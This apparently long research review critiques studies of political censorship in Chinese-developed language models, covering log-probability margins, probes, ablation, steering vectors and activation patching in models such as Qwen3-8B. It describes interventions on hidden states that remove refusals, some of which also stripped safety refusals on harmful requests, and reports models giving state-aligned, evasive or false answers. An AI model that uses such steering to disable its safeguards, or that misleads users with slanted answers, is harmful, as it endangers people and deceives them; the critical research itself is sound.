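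The comparison with a random ranking also weakens the claim. Excluding the neutral facts, the truth came first in 6 of 22 cases, or 27 percent, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. A model that consistently favoured the official account should do worse than chance. One success in five is not evidence of such a preference either, since a random ranking would do that badly or worse more than 60 percent of the time. The counts support the conclusion that the model favours the truth on neutrally framed facts and shows no clear tendency either way on the rest.

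This doesn't mean that the margin for each fact is close to zero, as one is −17.56. Politics could be pushing the individual margins up or down, but so could the wording of the statements.

### How length and wording affect the margin

Every token has a probability below 1, so each additional token lowers a statement's total log-probability. Suppose a true statement has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.0, and an official one has 12 tokens with an average of −2.5. The totals are −40 and −30, so the margin (true minus official) is −10, which favours the official statement. Dividing each total by its number of tokens would change the margin to +0.5, in favour of the true statement.

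Sanchez has also run into this problem in *NoetherSolve*, his software project that applies the same margin to scientific facts. Its documentation warns of "token-length bias" and advises users to shorten true statements and lengthen false ones until they roughly match. An expanded version gives figures for 77 subject areas. The true statement ranked first 64 percent of the time on average where it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shortest alternative, but only 7 percent where it was more than 2.5 times as long. In knot theory, true statements were at first almost eight times as long as the shortest alternative, and none ranked first. Evening out the lengths raised the share ranked first to 25 percent with no change to the model.

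A low pass rate on politically sensitive facts is evidence of censorship only if the pass rate is higher for statements of similar length about apolitical topics, such as knot theory.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens avoids penalising long statements for their length, but it introduces another bias, because long statements often contain many easily predicted words. The choice between sums and averages can reverse a result. On one set of carefully hedged statements about climate science, according to the documentation, the true statement ranked first 75 percent of the time with summed log-probabilities and never with averages. In *STEM Truth Oracle* (2026), an earlier study of 97 facts from mathematics and science, Sanchez preferred sums. A cautious study would report both measures and put little weight on facts where the two give different results.

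Even at equal lengths, a true statement often scores lower than a fluent false one. *NoetherSolve* reports a pass rate of 33 percent against plausible alternatives and 75 percent against nonsensical ones. State-approved accounts are fluent by design and appear often in print, so 33 percent may be a fairer benchmark for the political facts than 25 percent, though the subjects differ too much for a close comparison. The documentation also reports that models favour definite claims over hedged ones, which would help any official account stated without hedging.

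The *STEM Truth Oracle* study found that language models often rank a false statement above the true one even when the facts aren't political. Across six models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B, the share of true statements ranked first rose with size from 16 to 77 percent. Even at 77 percent, the true statement failed to rank first for nearly a quarter of the facts. Sanchez attributes these failures to true answers that are surprising given the training text. The same could happen with any historical fact that is rare in that text.

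Scoring yes-or-no answers avoids much of the trouble with length. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) turns statements about Taiwan and 1989 into yes-or-no questions and measures the probability of "yes", so all answers have the same length however long the statement is. For one model that allowed both methods, this probability had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of "yes" among 20 sampled answers, over 396 prompts, and the two figures always fell on the same side of one half. This is a useful check that the probabilities reflect what a model replies, which a margin between prepared sentences doesn't provide. However, a model could give the right yes-or-no verdict on a statement that it would never write itself.

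*Truth in Contrast* (2026) keeps the statement and changes what comes before it. Some lead-ins declare the statement true, such as "What follows is a true factual statement", and others declare it false. In its simplest form, with one lead-in of each kind, the comparison would be

$$\log P(s\mid \text{true lead-in})-\log P(s\mid \text{false lead-in})$$

The same tokens appear on both sides of the comparison, so a statement has no advantage for being short or containing common words. Applying this comparison to Sanchez's facts would show whether the −17.56 comes from the statement's content or its style. The result might still be misleading if official sources in the training text often introduce their account with phrases like "the facts are clear", because the model would then associate the lead-in with the official version.

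### A small module that corrects the ranking

Sanchez's second experiment asks whether the knowledge is there even where the truth loses. It adds a small trainable module after the last layer and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The module receives the final hidden state $h$ and produces an altered state $a(h)$, which takes the place of $h$ when the model scores the tokens:

$$z_t=a(h)\cdot u_t$$

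Here $u_t$ is again the fixed list of numbers for token $t$. Training adjusts only the module, to make the true statements score higher than their alternatives. Sanchez trained it on 15 of the 31 facts and tested it on the other 16, with five random splits for each of three model sizes (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters). Sanchez used anchored training to protect the model's other knowledge, and found no loss of that knowledge.

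The module ranked the truth first for all 15 training facts at every size. It did so for 11 to 39 percent of held-out facts, or about two to six out of 16. Sanchez traced the lack of any effect in earlier versions of the experiment to a way of calling Apple's machine-learning library MLX that returned zero for every adjustment without an error message. The module had never been learning, so those earlier results are uninformative.

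Sanchez takes the result as evidence that the model keeps the knowledge in its hidden states and suppresses it in the output. The perfect score on the training facts doesn't support this, because the module has about 786,000 adjustable parameters and only has to get 15 rankings right. Like Frank's probes with shuffled labels, it could probably fit 15 invented claims just as well. A good control would be to train the module on statements that no model could have learned and see whether it still gets all 15 right.

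Sanchez's other project, *NoetherSolve*, interprets the same kind of event in the opposite way. It takes a negative margin to mean that the model lacks the fact, and if a similar trained module turns the margin positive, the software records this as "knowledge injected". The *NoetherSolve* module works on token scores and the political one on hidden states, but this difference doesn't explain why a flipped margin should be evidence of existing knowledge in one project and of new knowledge in the other.

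The held-out facts are better evidence because the module never trained on them. What it learned from the training facts carried over to at least some of them. True statements may share a consistent pattern in the hidden states, which the module learned to use. Alternatively, the module may have learned to prefer certain wording. If the true statements tend to mention troops, arrests and protesters, and the alternatives tend to mention stability and progress, then raising the probability of the first group of words will also help on the held-out facts.

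This kind of shortcut is a known problem with sets of true and false statements. The project *judging by the cover* examined TruthfulQA, a widely used collection of questions about common misconceptions, and found that surface features such as negation, hedging and length help distinguish its true answers from its false ones. The project then removed enough questions to make these cues barely detectable. In five of nine families, training classifiers on the cleaned set significantly raised their accuracy on test questions where the false answer had the features typical of a true one.

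A similar test would work for the political module. It needs held-out statements that are critical of the Chinese government but false, such as a report of an invented massacre, and statements that are favourable and true. A module that had learned to use knowledge would raise the probability of true statements, whether critical or favourable. If it had learned to prefer criticism, it would raise the probability of critical statements even when they were false.

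Sanchez also tried the module on chat models, where it corrected the rankings, and used it while the model wrote text. The text was coherent and less censored when the module altered the hidden state only at the position from which the model was about to predict the next token, but incoherent when it altered every position. A version that adjusted the token scores directly never produced coherent text. These results show that correcting a hidden state can change what a model writes, but text can be less censored without being accurate. It matters more whether the new text contains correct details that appeared in none of the training statements, because a module that had only learned to favour certain words could not supply them.

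### The two baselines

To judge the held-out results, readers need to know how often the true answer came first without the module. The paper puts this baseline at 45 percent (14 of 31) in its framing analysis but at 6.5 percent (2 of 31) in its experiments with the module.

The module's two to six successes are an improvement over a baseline of 6.5 percent, or about one fact in 16. Against a baseline of 45 percent, or about seven in 16, they would mean that the module made the ranking of unseen facts worse.

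One possible explanation is how the module experiments turned hidden states into token scores. Besides the output list $u_t$, a language model has an input embedding for every token, the list of numbers it looks up when it reads the token. Some models use the same list for both purposes, and others learn them separately. Sanchez's code for the module multiplied the hidden state by the input embeddings, which are the wrong numbers in a model with separate lists.

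Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the 4-billion-parameter model uses the same list of token vectors for input and output, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models use separate lists. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same for the base versions. So at the two larger sizes, the scores in the module experiments would have had little relation to the model's real predictions.

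Length could then account for a figure as low as 6.5 percent. A random ranking would put the truth first in about eight of 31 cases, and would put it first in two or fewer less than 1 percent of the time. But uninformative scores favour shorter statements. If every one of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary is about equally likely, each token lowers a statement's score by $\log 151{,}936$, or about 11.9. A statement that is two tokens longer than its rival therefore scores nearly 24 points lower, a gap larger than either of the Tiananmen margins. The shortest statement would nearly always come first, so the truth would rarely do so unless it was the shortest.

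The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter model also has a baseline of 6.5 percent. Its input and output lists are the same, so the code used the right numbers. It is also odd that three models of different sizes each got exactly two facts right, since larger models usually do better. This suggests that the result depends more on the statements, or on another scoring step that all three experiments share, than on what the models know. A real difference in ability between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models might explain part of the gap, but not the low figures at the larger sizes.

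Switching off the module and scoring all 31 facts with the normal output layer at each model size would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until someone does this, 45 percent is the more believable baseline for Qwen3-8B-Base. The module's held-out scores at the larger sizes are hard to interpret, because a module trained with the wrong token lists would have learned partly to compensate for the mismatch.

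### From a low margin to suppression

A claim that a model suppresses a fact requires evidence that the model has learned it. The eight neutral facts that passed show that Qwen3-8B-Base has learned something about sensitive subjects, but not that it has learned the other facts, for which it gave the true answer a lower probability than the false one. A model can have learned that protests took place in Beijing in 1989 without having reliable information about how they ended.

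*Inside-Out* (Ben David, Ofek and colleagues, 2025) makes the question more precise by defining a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. This measures external knowledge if the scores come from the output probabilities, and internal knowledge if they come from the model's internal computations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge.

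Sanchez's margin is a stricter version of the external measure. A true statement that beats two of its three alternatives scores 2/3 on the external measure, but its margin is negative, so it counts as a complete failure. Scoring each pair separately would show how many of the 17 failures were near misses. The correction module is closer to an internal measure because it reads the hidden states, but it would need the controls described above to rule out wording and memorisation as explanations.

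Even a clear gap between what a model knows and what it says wouldn't be enough to show censorship, because models often fail to produce facts they have stored. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. They still missed 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. Evidence of political suppression would have to show that models fail more often on sensitive facts than on equally obscure facts about other subjects.

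Sanchez describes suppression as a feature of models that have been through alignment training, but Qwen3-8B-Base had no such training. Chat training therefore can't be the direct cause of its rankings, but it could have affected them indirectly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that Alibaba used earlier Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training text, including textbooks and question-and-answer material. Any tendency those models had to avoid or reframe political subjects could have passed into the base model that way, as could the accounts in state media. The margins alone can't distinguish either explanation from a lack of accurate text.

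## Four models that detect the same topics and answer differently

Sanchez scored prepared sentences, which is weak evidence of how a chat model replies to a question. Frank collected replies as well as probe scores. Two people independently classified 128 Chinese-language answers from four of the models he had probed. The table shows their labels beside each model's probe accuracy on held-out topics.

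| Model | Held-out probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 91.7% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.9% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

The rows add up to more than 100 percent because one answer can have several labels, for example if it is both propaganda and factually wrong. The probe scores come from a different version of the paper, in which three of the figures are one to three points lower than those given earlier.

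The four models' probe scores differ by only a few questions out of 48, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the party line in 30 of its 32 answers and GLM-4 never did. If detecting a sensitive topic were enough to produce the party line, GLM-4 would give it too. The argument holds even if the probes detect only that a question is about China, because that information is present in all four models and they still answer differently.

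Probes are less accurate in the middle layers of GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, the two models that produce little or no propaganda. Weaker detection doesn't fully explain their answers, because the probes do about equally well on both models in those layers, yet GLM-4 gave 28 accurate answers and Phi-4-mini gave 11. Detection may make some responses more likely, but it doesn't determine which one the model gives.

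Each model apparently answered the 16 questions in Frank's Chinese set twice, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Frank reports 29 propaganda answers out of 64 for the unaltered models and the same number after removing an irrelevant direction from their hidden states, which add up to the table's total of 58. This hardly affects the contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4, since a split of about 15 out of 16 against 0 out of 16 would occur by chance less than once in a million.

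Phi-4-mini's evasions are harder to interpret. The two raters' agreement on evasion had a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.79 for propaganda and 0.68 for accuracy, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All 16 questions also have accusatory or provocative wording, and Frank found that Phi-4-mini refuses only questions of that kind, so some of its evasions may be a reaction to the tone.

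The four models aren't fully independent. DeepSeek built its small model from Qwen2.5, so the two models that mostly gave propaganda have a common origin. Frank also fitted the probes on different questions from the ones the models answered here. Scoring the same 16 questions with the probes would make the comparison more direct.

### The same models in English and Chinese

A model's answer can also change with the language of the question. The clearest example in Frank's data is GLM-Z1, which answered all 32 English questions in detail and accurately, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. (Frank's tables disagree on whether it refused three or four of the 16.)

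This is good evidence of suppression, because the English answers show that the model has the information. A model can also fail to recall in one language what it learned in another, but we would expect that to produce vague or mistaken answers more than refusals.

Other rows in the same comparison are weaker evidence that language affects refusals. Qwen3-8B refused four of 32 questions in English (12.5 percent) and four of 16 in Chinese (25 percent), but the two sets aren't directly comparable. The English set includes neutral and mildly pointed questions, while the Chinese set has only the two harshest wordings. If all four English refusals were to harsh questions, the refusal rate on comparable questions was the same in both languages.

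Refusal counts can also miss a change in how models withhold help. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Chinese-developed models deflected 23 percent of political requests made in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels, but only 2 percent of those made in English. Counting only refusals would make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

The same study also found a gap between recognition and response without using probes. It had models rate how far a request involved organising other people. DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 correctly labelled political criticism that involved no organising 95.2 percent of the time. The Chinese-developed models still refused 42 percent of anti-government requests of this kind. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the classification test was in Chinese and the refusal test was in English, and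 the refusal figure also includes ByteDance's Doubao. But a failure to tell criticism from organising can't explain most of those refusals.

### Yi-1.5-9B and the routing hypothesis

Frank presents Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as a clean case of detection without censorship. Probes detect political content in the model with high accuracy, but it refused no political questions in English and one out of 16 (6.2 percent) in Chinese. He concludes that its training never gave it a policy for acting on what it detects.

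The evidence for this is thin. Frank left Yi out of his main results because of data quality problems, and he gives neither a held-out probe score for it nor a rating of how closely its answers follow the government's account. The Qwen3.5 models also refused none of the Chinese questions, yet their answers got the most state-aligned rating possible. A model that never refuses may still be heavily censored, so someone would have to read Yi's answers to find out whether it is. GLM-4 is a better example of Frank's point because it has a held-out score and human raters found most of its answers accurate.

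Frank attributes all these differences to routing. He calls this a descriptive framework and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. One alternative is that the models learned different accounts of the same events and repeat the most likely one. Qwen2.5-7B might give the party line in Chinese because most of the Chinese text it trained on does, with no separate step that selects a response based on the topic. GLM-Z1's refusals are harder to explain this way, because it gives the facts in English.

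In a small test with eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts, Frank found a direction for gender stereotypes whose removal did not change the model's behaviour. He reads this as detection without routing, and he reads a change in behaviour after removing a political direction as evidence of routing. Both readings may be right, but the results give the framework little support because it can explain either outcome. A useful test would use separate evidence to predict in advance which models will behave differently when a direction is removed.

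### What ablation tests

Ablation removes a direction from the hidden states while the model runs. Unlike a probe, it can test whether that direction affects the answer, as the earlier toy model shows. The toy model's hidden state for the Tiananmen question was $(3, 2, -1)$, which gave the official word an 88 percent chance. Setting the first number to zero lowers the probe's score from 0.75 to −2.25, so the probe now labels the question ordinary, but the official word still has an 88 percent chance. Setting the third number to zero instead leaves the probe's label at "sensitive" but makes the two words equally likely.

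Ablation therefore identifies the number that the answer depends on. Pushing the hidden state further along a direction is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can also change the behaviour.

Frank's "ablation" test on Qwen3-8B did more than remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. In his formula, a strength of 1 removes that part, but he used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse it. At a strength of 2 the reversed part keeps its original size, and at 20 it is 19 times as large.

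### Qwen3-8B names the wrong events

The intervention stopped all refusals by Qwen3-8B, but only one percent of its 96 answers at various intervention strengths were accurate. In 39 percent, the model described the wrong event, such as Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party in the 1950s. Another 20 percent gave the wrong date, 14 percent lost the topic and 19 percent were garbled. Frank says that 72 percent contain a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to 59 percent, so the larger figure seems to include the answers that lost the topic.

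Frank's explanation, that the direction carries both factual knowledge and a signal to censor, is plausible. But the interventions were strong, and he notes that the text loses coherence at a strength of 20. Interventions that strong might make a model confuse events even if the direction had little to do with its knowledge of them.

Frank's later paper, *How Alignment Routes*, supports this second explanation. When he gradually weakened the sensitive signal in the same model, Qwen3-8B, its answers about Tiananmen went from refusal through evasion to facts. This very different outcome suggests that the wrong events came at least partly from how he carried out the first intervention. However, the later result covers only eight prompts, all about Tiananmen, which was the only one of 15 political categories that the model refused consistently.

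For comparison, Frank removed a safety direction, the difference between the model's average states for harmful and harmless requests, from Qwen3-8B. None of the 48 answers named a wrong event, but 35 percent were still refusals, 23 percent were evasive and none was fully accurate. Frank nevertheless writes that this removed political censorship. The figures combine several intervention strengths, so the stronger interventions may have done better.

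### Two more accurate answers out of 32

Frank claims more broadly that ablation cleanly removes censorship from the other three models he tested, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, and that they then answer correctly. His evidence is 32 answers per condition across the three models. The counts below come from his percentages.

| Human label | Unaltered | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
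|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the political direction raised accurate answers from 46.9 to 53.1 percent, an increase of two answers, and reduced evasive answers from six to four. If that direction made these models censor, removing it should have eliminated most of the evasions. When partly factual answers also count as successes, the total rises from 20 to 24. Removing the safety direction instead raises it to 25, so the improvement isn't specific to the political direction.

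The panel is more convincing as evidence that the intervention did little visible damage to what the three models could say about the subject. Unlike Qwen3-8B, none of them named a wrong event afterward. But this doesn't show that the intervention restored accurate answers that the models had previously suppressed.

The choice of questions made a large effect unlikely. Frank used his English set for the panel, and most of these three models' answers were already accurate or partly factual before he changed anything. Removing the direction while DeepSeek-R1-7B answered the Chinese questions would have been a much better test, because it gave propaganda in 78 percent of its Chinese answers.

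The refusal counts have the same problem. Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, while removing directions for sentiment, formality or a random quantity never changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 points. But before any direction was removed, GLM-4 refused only five of the 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini three and DeepSeek-R1-7B two. Removing an irrelevant direction changed DeepSeek-R1-7B's count by as many as two refusals, or 4.2 points, so the effect of removing the political direction is hard to distinguish from that.

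Frank had chosen the intervention's strength using some of the same Tiananmen questions he then tested on Qwen3-8B, so he repeated the experiment with separate questions. The altered model refused almost none of the new test questions, but the unaltered model hadn't refused any of them either. The check therefore shows that the intervention seldom causes refusals, but not whether it removes them on questions that weren't used to choose the strength.

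### Directions change with the prompts and the model

Ablating a direction computed from Tiananmen questions cut refusals on that topic from about 100 percent to zero in Qwen3-8B. Frank also computed a direction from questions on eight topics, but ablating it lowered refusals only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent of 72 prompts, a difference of roughly four answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that ablation eliminates refusal in every model. It also suggests that either Qwen3-8B has no single direction that controls censorship across topics, or averaging over many topics doesn't find it.

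Applying Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4 barely changed refusals, which went from five to four out of 48. The cosine between the two models' directions was 0.004. Frank takes this to mean that each developer's training produces its own routing. The result is weak evidence for that, because nothing in separate training makes two models store the same information in the same positions of their hidden states. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.004 would be expected even if both models represented the topic in the same way but in different coordinates.

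A fairer comparison would first match up the two models' representations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for features without starting from labelled prompts. It identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and uses 30 neutrally worded questions to test whether strengthening or weakening the feature changes the answers.

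The number of prompts matters too. Frank tested whether political censorship and refusals of harmful requests use the same direction, first estimating the safety direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Yi, its cosine with the political direction was 0.83, which suggested that the two nearly coincide. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06, while GLM-4's rose from −0.11 to 0.93 at the same early layer. When Frank replaced the political questions with a broader set, the 0.93 fell to 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

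So eight pairs can give the opposite of the right answer. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs of safety prompts for such comparisons. The political direction he removed in the ablation experiments came from only 24 pairs. It was unstable in GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, two of the three models in the panel, which may be another reason for the small effect there.

### Directions for refusing and for skipping the reasoning

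Other researchers have looked for directions linked to the response instead of the topic. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, grouped prompts by how likely a model was to refuse them and computed a "refusal–compliance" vector from the difference between the groups. They tested it in eight chat models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, moving Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states towards compliance lowered the average probability of refusal from 0.91 to 0.06. Moving the states the other way made the models refuse harmless requests.

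Cyberey and Evans also studied three small models that DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5 and trained to reason like R1. On 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, these models often ended their reasoning immediately and went straight to the answer. The smallest model did this on 60 percent of the prompts and the two larger ones on about 75 percent, but none did it on more than about 5 percent of harmful or harmless prompts. The researchers call this "thought suppression".

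In many cases the models skipped the reasoning without refusing. The 7-billion-parameter model, the same one that Frank tested, did this on about 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, and those answers often followed the government's position. A count of refusals would miss nearly all of these cases. The rates may be somewhat inflated for this model family, because one of the two sources of sensitive prompts had selected questions that an earlier Qwen model refused.

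Cyberey and Evans also found a vector for this behaviour. Their intervention on the 7-billion-parameter model has a neutral setting that moves each hidden state to a midpoint along the vector's direction. The model is then about equally likely to reason or to skip reasoning, which is decent evidence that the vector affects whether the model reasons.

The evidence for recovered knowledge is much weaker because it consists of examples. After the intervention, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. Its answer about Taiwan changed from the One-China principle to a more mixed view, and under a stronger intervention it called Taiwan an independent nation. This last change is better described as a change of position than as recovery of a suppressed fact. If the strength of the intervention determines which political view the model expresses,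 an uncensored-sounding answer isn't necessarily what the model would have said without censorship training.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) measured the effect on a larger scale, using 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and an AI judge to classify the answers. The best intervention lowered the refusal rate of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next from 92.35 percent to 23.82 percent, a much larger change than in Frank's panel. The model still refused 99 percent of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

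However, the judge's definition of refusal also includes state-aligned answers, changes of subject and omissions, which helps explain why the starting rate is so much higher than in Frank's counts. The fall to 23.82 percent means that the judge counted far fewer answers of all these kinds. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know how many of the new answers were correct.

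Two 4-billion-parameter models lost many of their safety refusals along with the political ones. Their refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 99 to 55 percent and from 98 to 78 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in similar ways, while large ones represent different kinds separately. But seven other versions of the intervention on the 80-billion-parameter model lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests to between 81 and 92 percent. The separation therefore depends on how one estimates the direction as well as on model size.

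Both studies group prompts in a way that mixes the topic with the response. García-Ferrero and colleagues compared refused questions on Chinese politics with answered questions on general subjects, so their directions could represent politics, refusal or both. Comparing questions on the same topic that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would separate the two better. Their results still support the idea that changing hidden states can change whether a model answers, but they provide much less evidence about whether its answers are true.

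### From refusal to state-aligned framing in Qwen models

Frank argues that newer Qwen models have largely replaced refusals with state-aligned framing, in which the model answers but follows the government's account. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each answer to the 16 Chinese questions from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The average ratings exclude refusals.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average rating |
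|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then fell across the three generations. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock replies that the judge marked as similar to refusals. If these count as refusals, the drop is from four for Qwen3-8B to two for Qwen3.5-9B, which could easily be chance. The ratings were already close to the maximum in 2024. The table does support the claim that a model can refuse nothing and still give heavily state-aligned answers.

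The judge may also be unreliable. Gemini labelled 43 of the 96 answers in the ablation panel as evasive in the government's favour, but the human rater agreed on only 14 and considered about half of the other 29 partly factual. A judge with this tendency could also overrate how state-aligned answers are, and nobody has checked the 5.00 ratings against human labels.

Still, the judge gave answers to matched questions about Western events an average rating of about 1, so it isn't labelling everything as propaganda. For the four models at the start of this section, its average ratings were 1.08 for GLM-4, 1.83 for Phi-4-mini, 3.54 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 4.33 for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of propaganda that human raters found follows the same order, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than the exact scores.

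*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in a much larger study of models that process images as well as text. The study tested nine models, including four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 trials per model. State-aligned framing rose with each Qwen generation, from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and then 2.0 percent, but rose to 4.6 percent in the newest generation.

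The many trials make each rate fairly precise, but there are only four generations. Four values can come in 24 orders, two of which rise or fall throughout, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, in the test that Yang and colleagues used. The newest model is also slightly larger than the others and has a different architecture, so a deliberate change in how Alibaba trains its models is only one possible cause.

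Better image recognition could be another explanation. A model that doesn't recognise a photograph of the 1989 protests can't give the official account of them. Yang and colleagues raise this problem when comparing images with text. Framing appeared in 36.5 percent of answers when they named the subject in writing, but in 9.8 percent when they showed a picture of it. If newer Qwen models recognise more of the pictures, framing could rise without any change in how the models treat subjects they recognise. Comparing the generations on the written questions alone would help to separate these explanations.

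Prompt language had a clearer effect. Framing appeared in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones, and was more common in Chinese for every model, including the two from outside China. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese. These results differ from Frank's, where several models refused more in Chinese, and are closer to the pattern of deflection in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

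The AI judges in this study also erred in the opposite direction from Frank's. Yang and colleagues had three human experts label 200 of the answers. Their main judge found only 44 percent of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, although it was right 86 percent of the time when it applied the label. The two studies used different judges and definitions, and Frank's comparison used answers from models with altered hidden states, many of them incomplete. No general correction for AI judges would work for both. The experts also agreed less about framing than about anything else they labelled, so some of the judge's apparent misses are answers on which people disagree too.

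## Tracing the step from detection to refusal inside Qwen3-8B

Interventions on whole hidden states can change whether a model refuses, but they don't identify which parts of the model connect a sensitive topic to a refusal. Frank tried to identify those parts in *How Alignment Routes*, first released in April 2026 and revised up to October, with Qwen3-8B as his most detailed case. He reports that a signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, a small component in layer 17 detects it, and components in layers 22 and 23 strengthen it, which moves the model towards refusal.

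The evidence that the layer-17 component influences the later ones is fairly good. The evidence that it controls whether Qwen3-8B refuses is much weaker.

### Attention heads and attribution

Each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers has 32 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head combines information from the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. The MLP processes each token's hidden state separately and also adds its result. The final hidden state is therefore a sum,

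$$h = x_0 + \sum_c x_c$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers and $x_c$ is what component $c$ added.

This makes it possible to divide the model's preference for refusing among its components. Frank takes a fixed set $R$ of tokens that begin refusals, averages their output lists $u_r$, and subtracts the output list $u_a$ of the first meaningful token in the model's reply to the matched control question:

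$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}u_r - u_a, \qquad A_c = x_c\cdot d$$

$A_c$ is the component's attribution. The model rescales $h$ before it scores tokens, and Frank holds that scale fixed so that the contributions still add up. He calculates $A_c$ for the sensitive question and for its control, and uses the difference. A high value means the component pushes directly towards refusal on the sensitive question. It doesn't show what would happen if the component were removed, and it leaves out any influence that passes through other components.

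### Swapping a head and switching it off

Testing whether an activation influences the answer requires changing that activation. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation swapping with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves an activation from the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

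Frank does this for one attention head at a time, using pairs such as the same question about Tiananmen and the Berlin Wall. The model first writes a short reply to the control question $c$. He then measures how unlikely that reply is after each prompt, as the average negative log-probability per token, $\ell$. The reply is normally less likely after the sensitive question $s$, and the gap is $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$. Two swaps show how much of the gap depends on the head:

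$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,\text{head from } c)}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,\text{head from } s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

Frank averages the top and bottom of each fraction over all pairs before dividing.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how a head's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ greatly. If a refusal needs two heads to be active together, removing the signal from either one prevents it, but supplying the signal to only one does nothing. If either head is enough, supplying the signal to one produces the refusal, and removing the signal from one does nothing. Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a candidate trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier, which strengthens a signal from elsewhere.

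He also sets a head's output to zero and recalculates the attributions of later heads, which shows whether they depend on it. This is a cruder test than swapping because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, zero has no special meaning for a model and can produce states unlike any it normally has. A swap changes only what differs between the two prompts.

### The candidate trigger in layer 17

Attribution alone would have missed the candidate, head 17 in layer 17, which ranked below 150th among the model's 1,152 heads. Most of the largest attributions were in layers 28 to 35. Frank found the head by altering heads one at a time along the political direction and measuring how much more likely the control reply became. It ranked sixth in that screen, and the top ten heads went on to the swapping test.

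Among those ten, head 17 had the strongest combination of necessity (1.127 percent) and sufficiency (0.336 percent). If the control reply had an average negative log-probability of 1 per token after the control question and 5 after the sensitive one, swapping this head would lower the 5 to about 4.955. To test whether such a small effect could be due to chance, Frank randomly reversed the signs of the results for individual pairs, repeating this 10,000 times. The combined score never reached the real one, even when he took the best of the ten heads each time.

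So the effect is probably real but tiny, and one of the 1,142 heads that Frank didn't swap could have a larger effect. His results for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B depended on the initial screen. One screen led to a head with a necessity of 1.3 percent and another to a head with 2.0 percent, although the second head's sufficiency was slightly negative.

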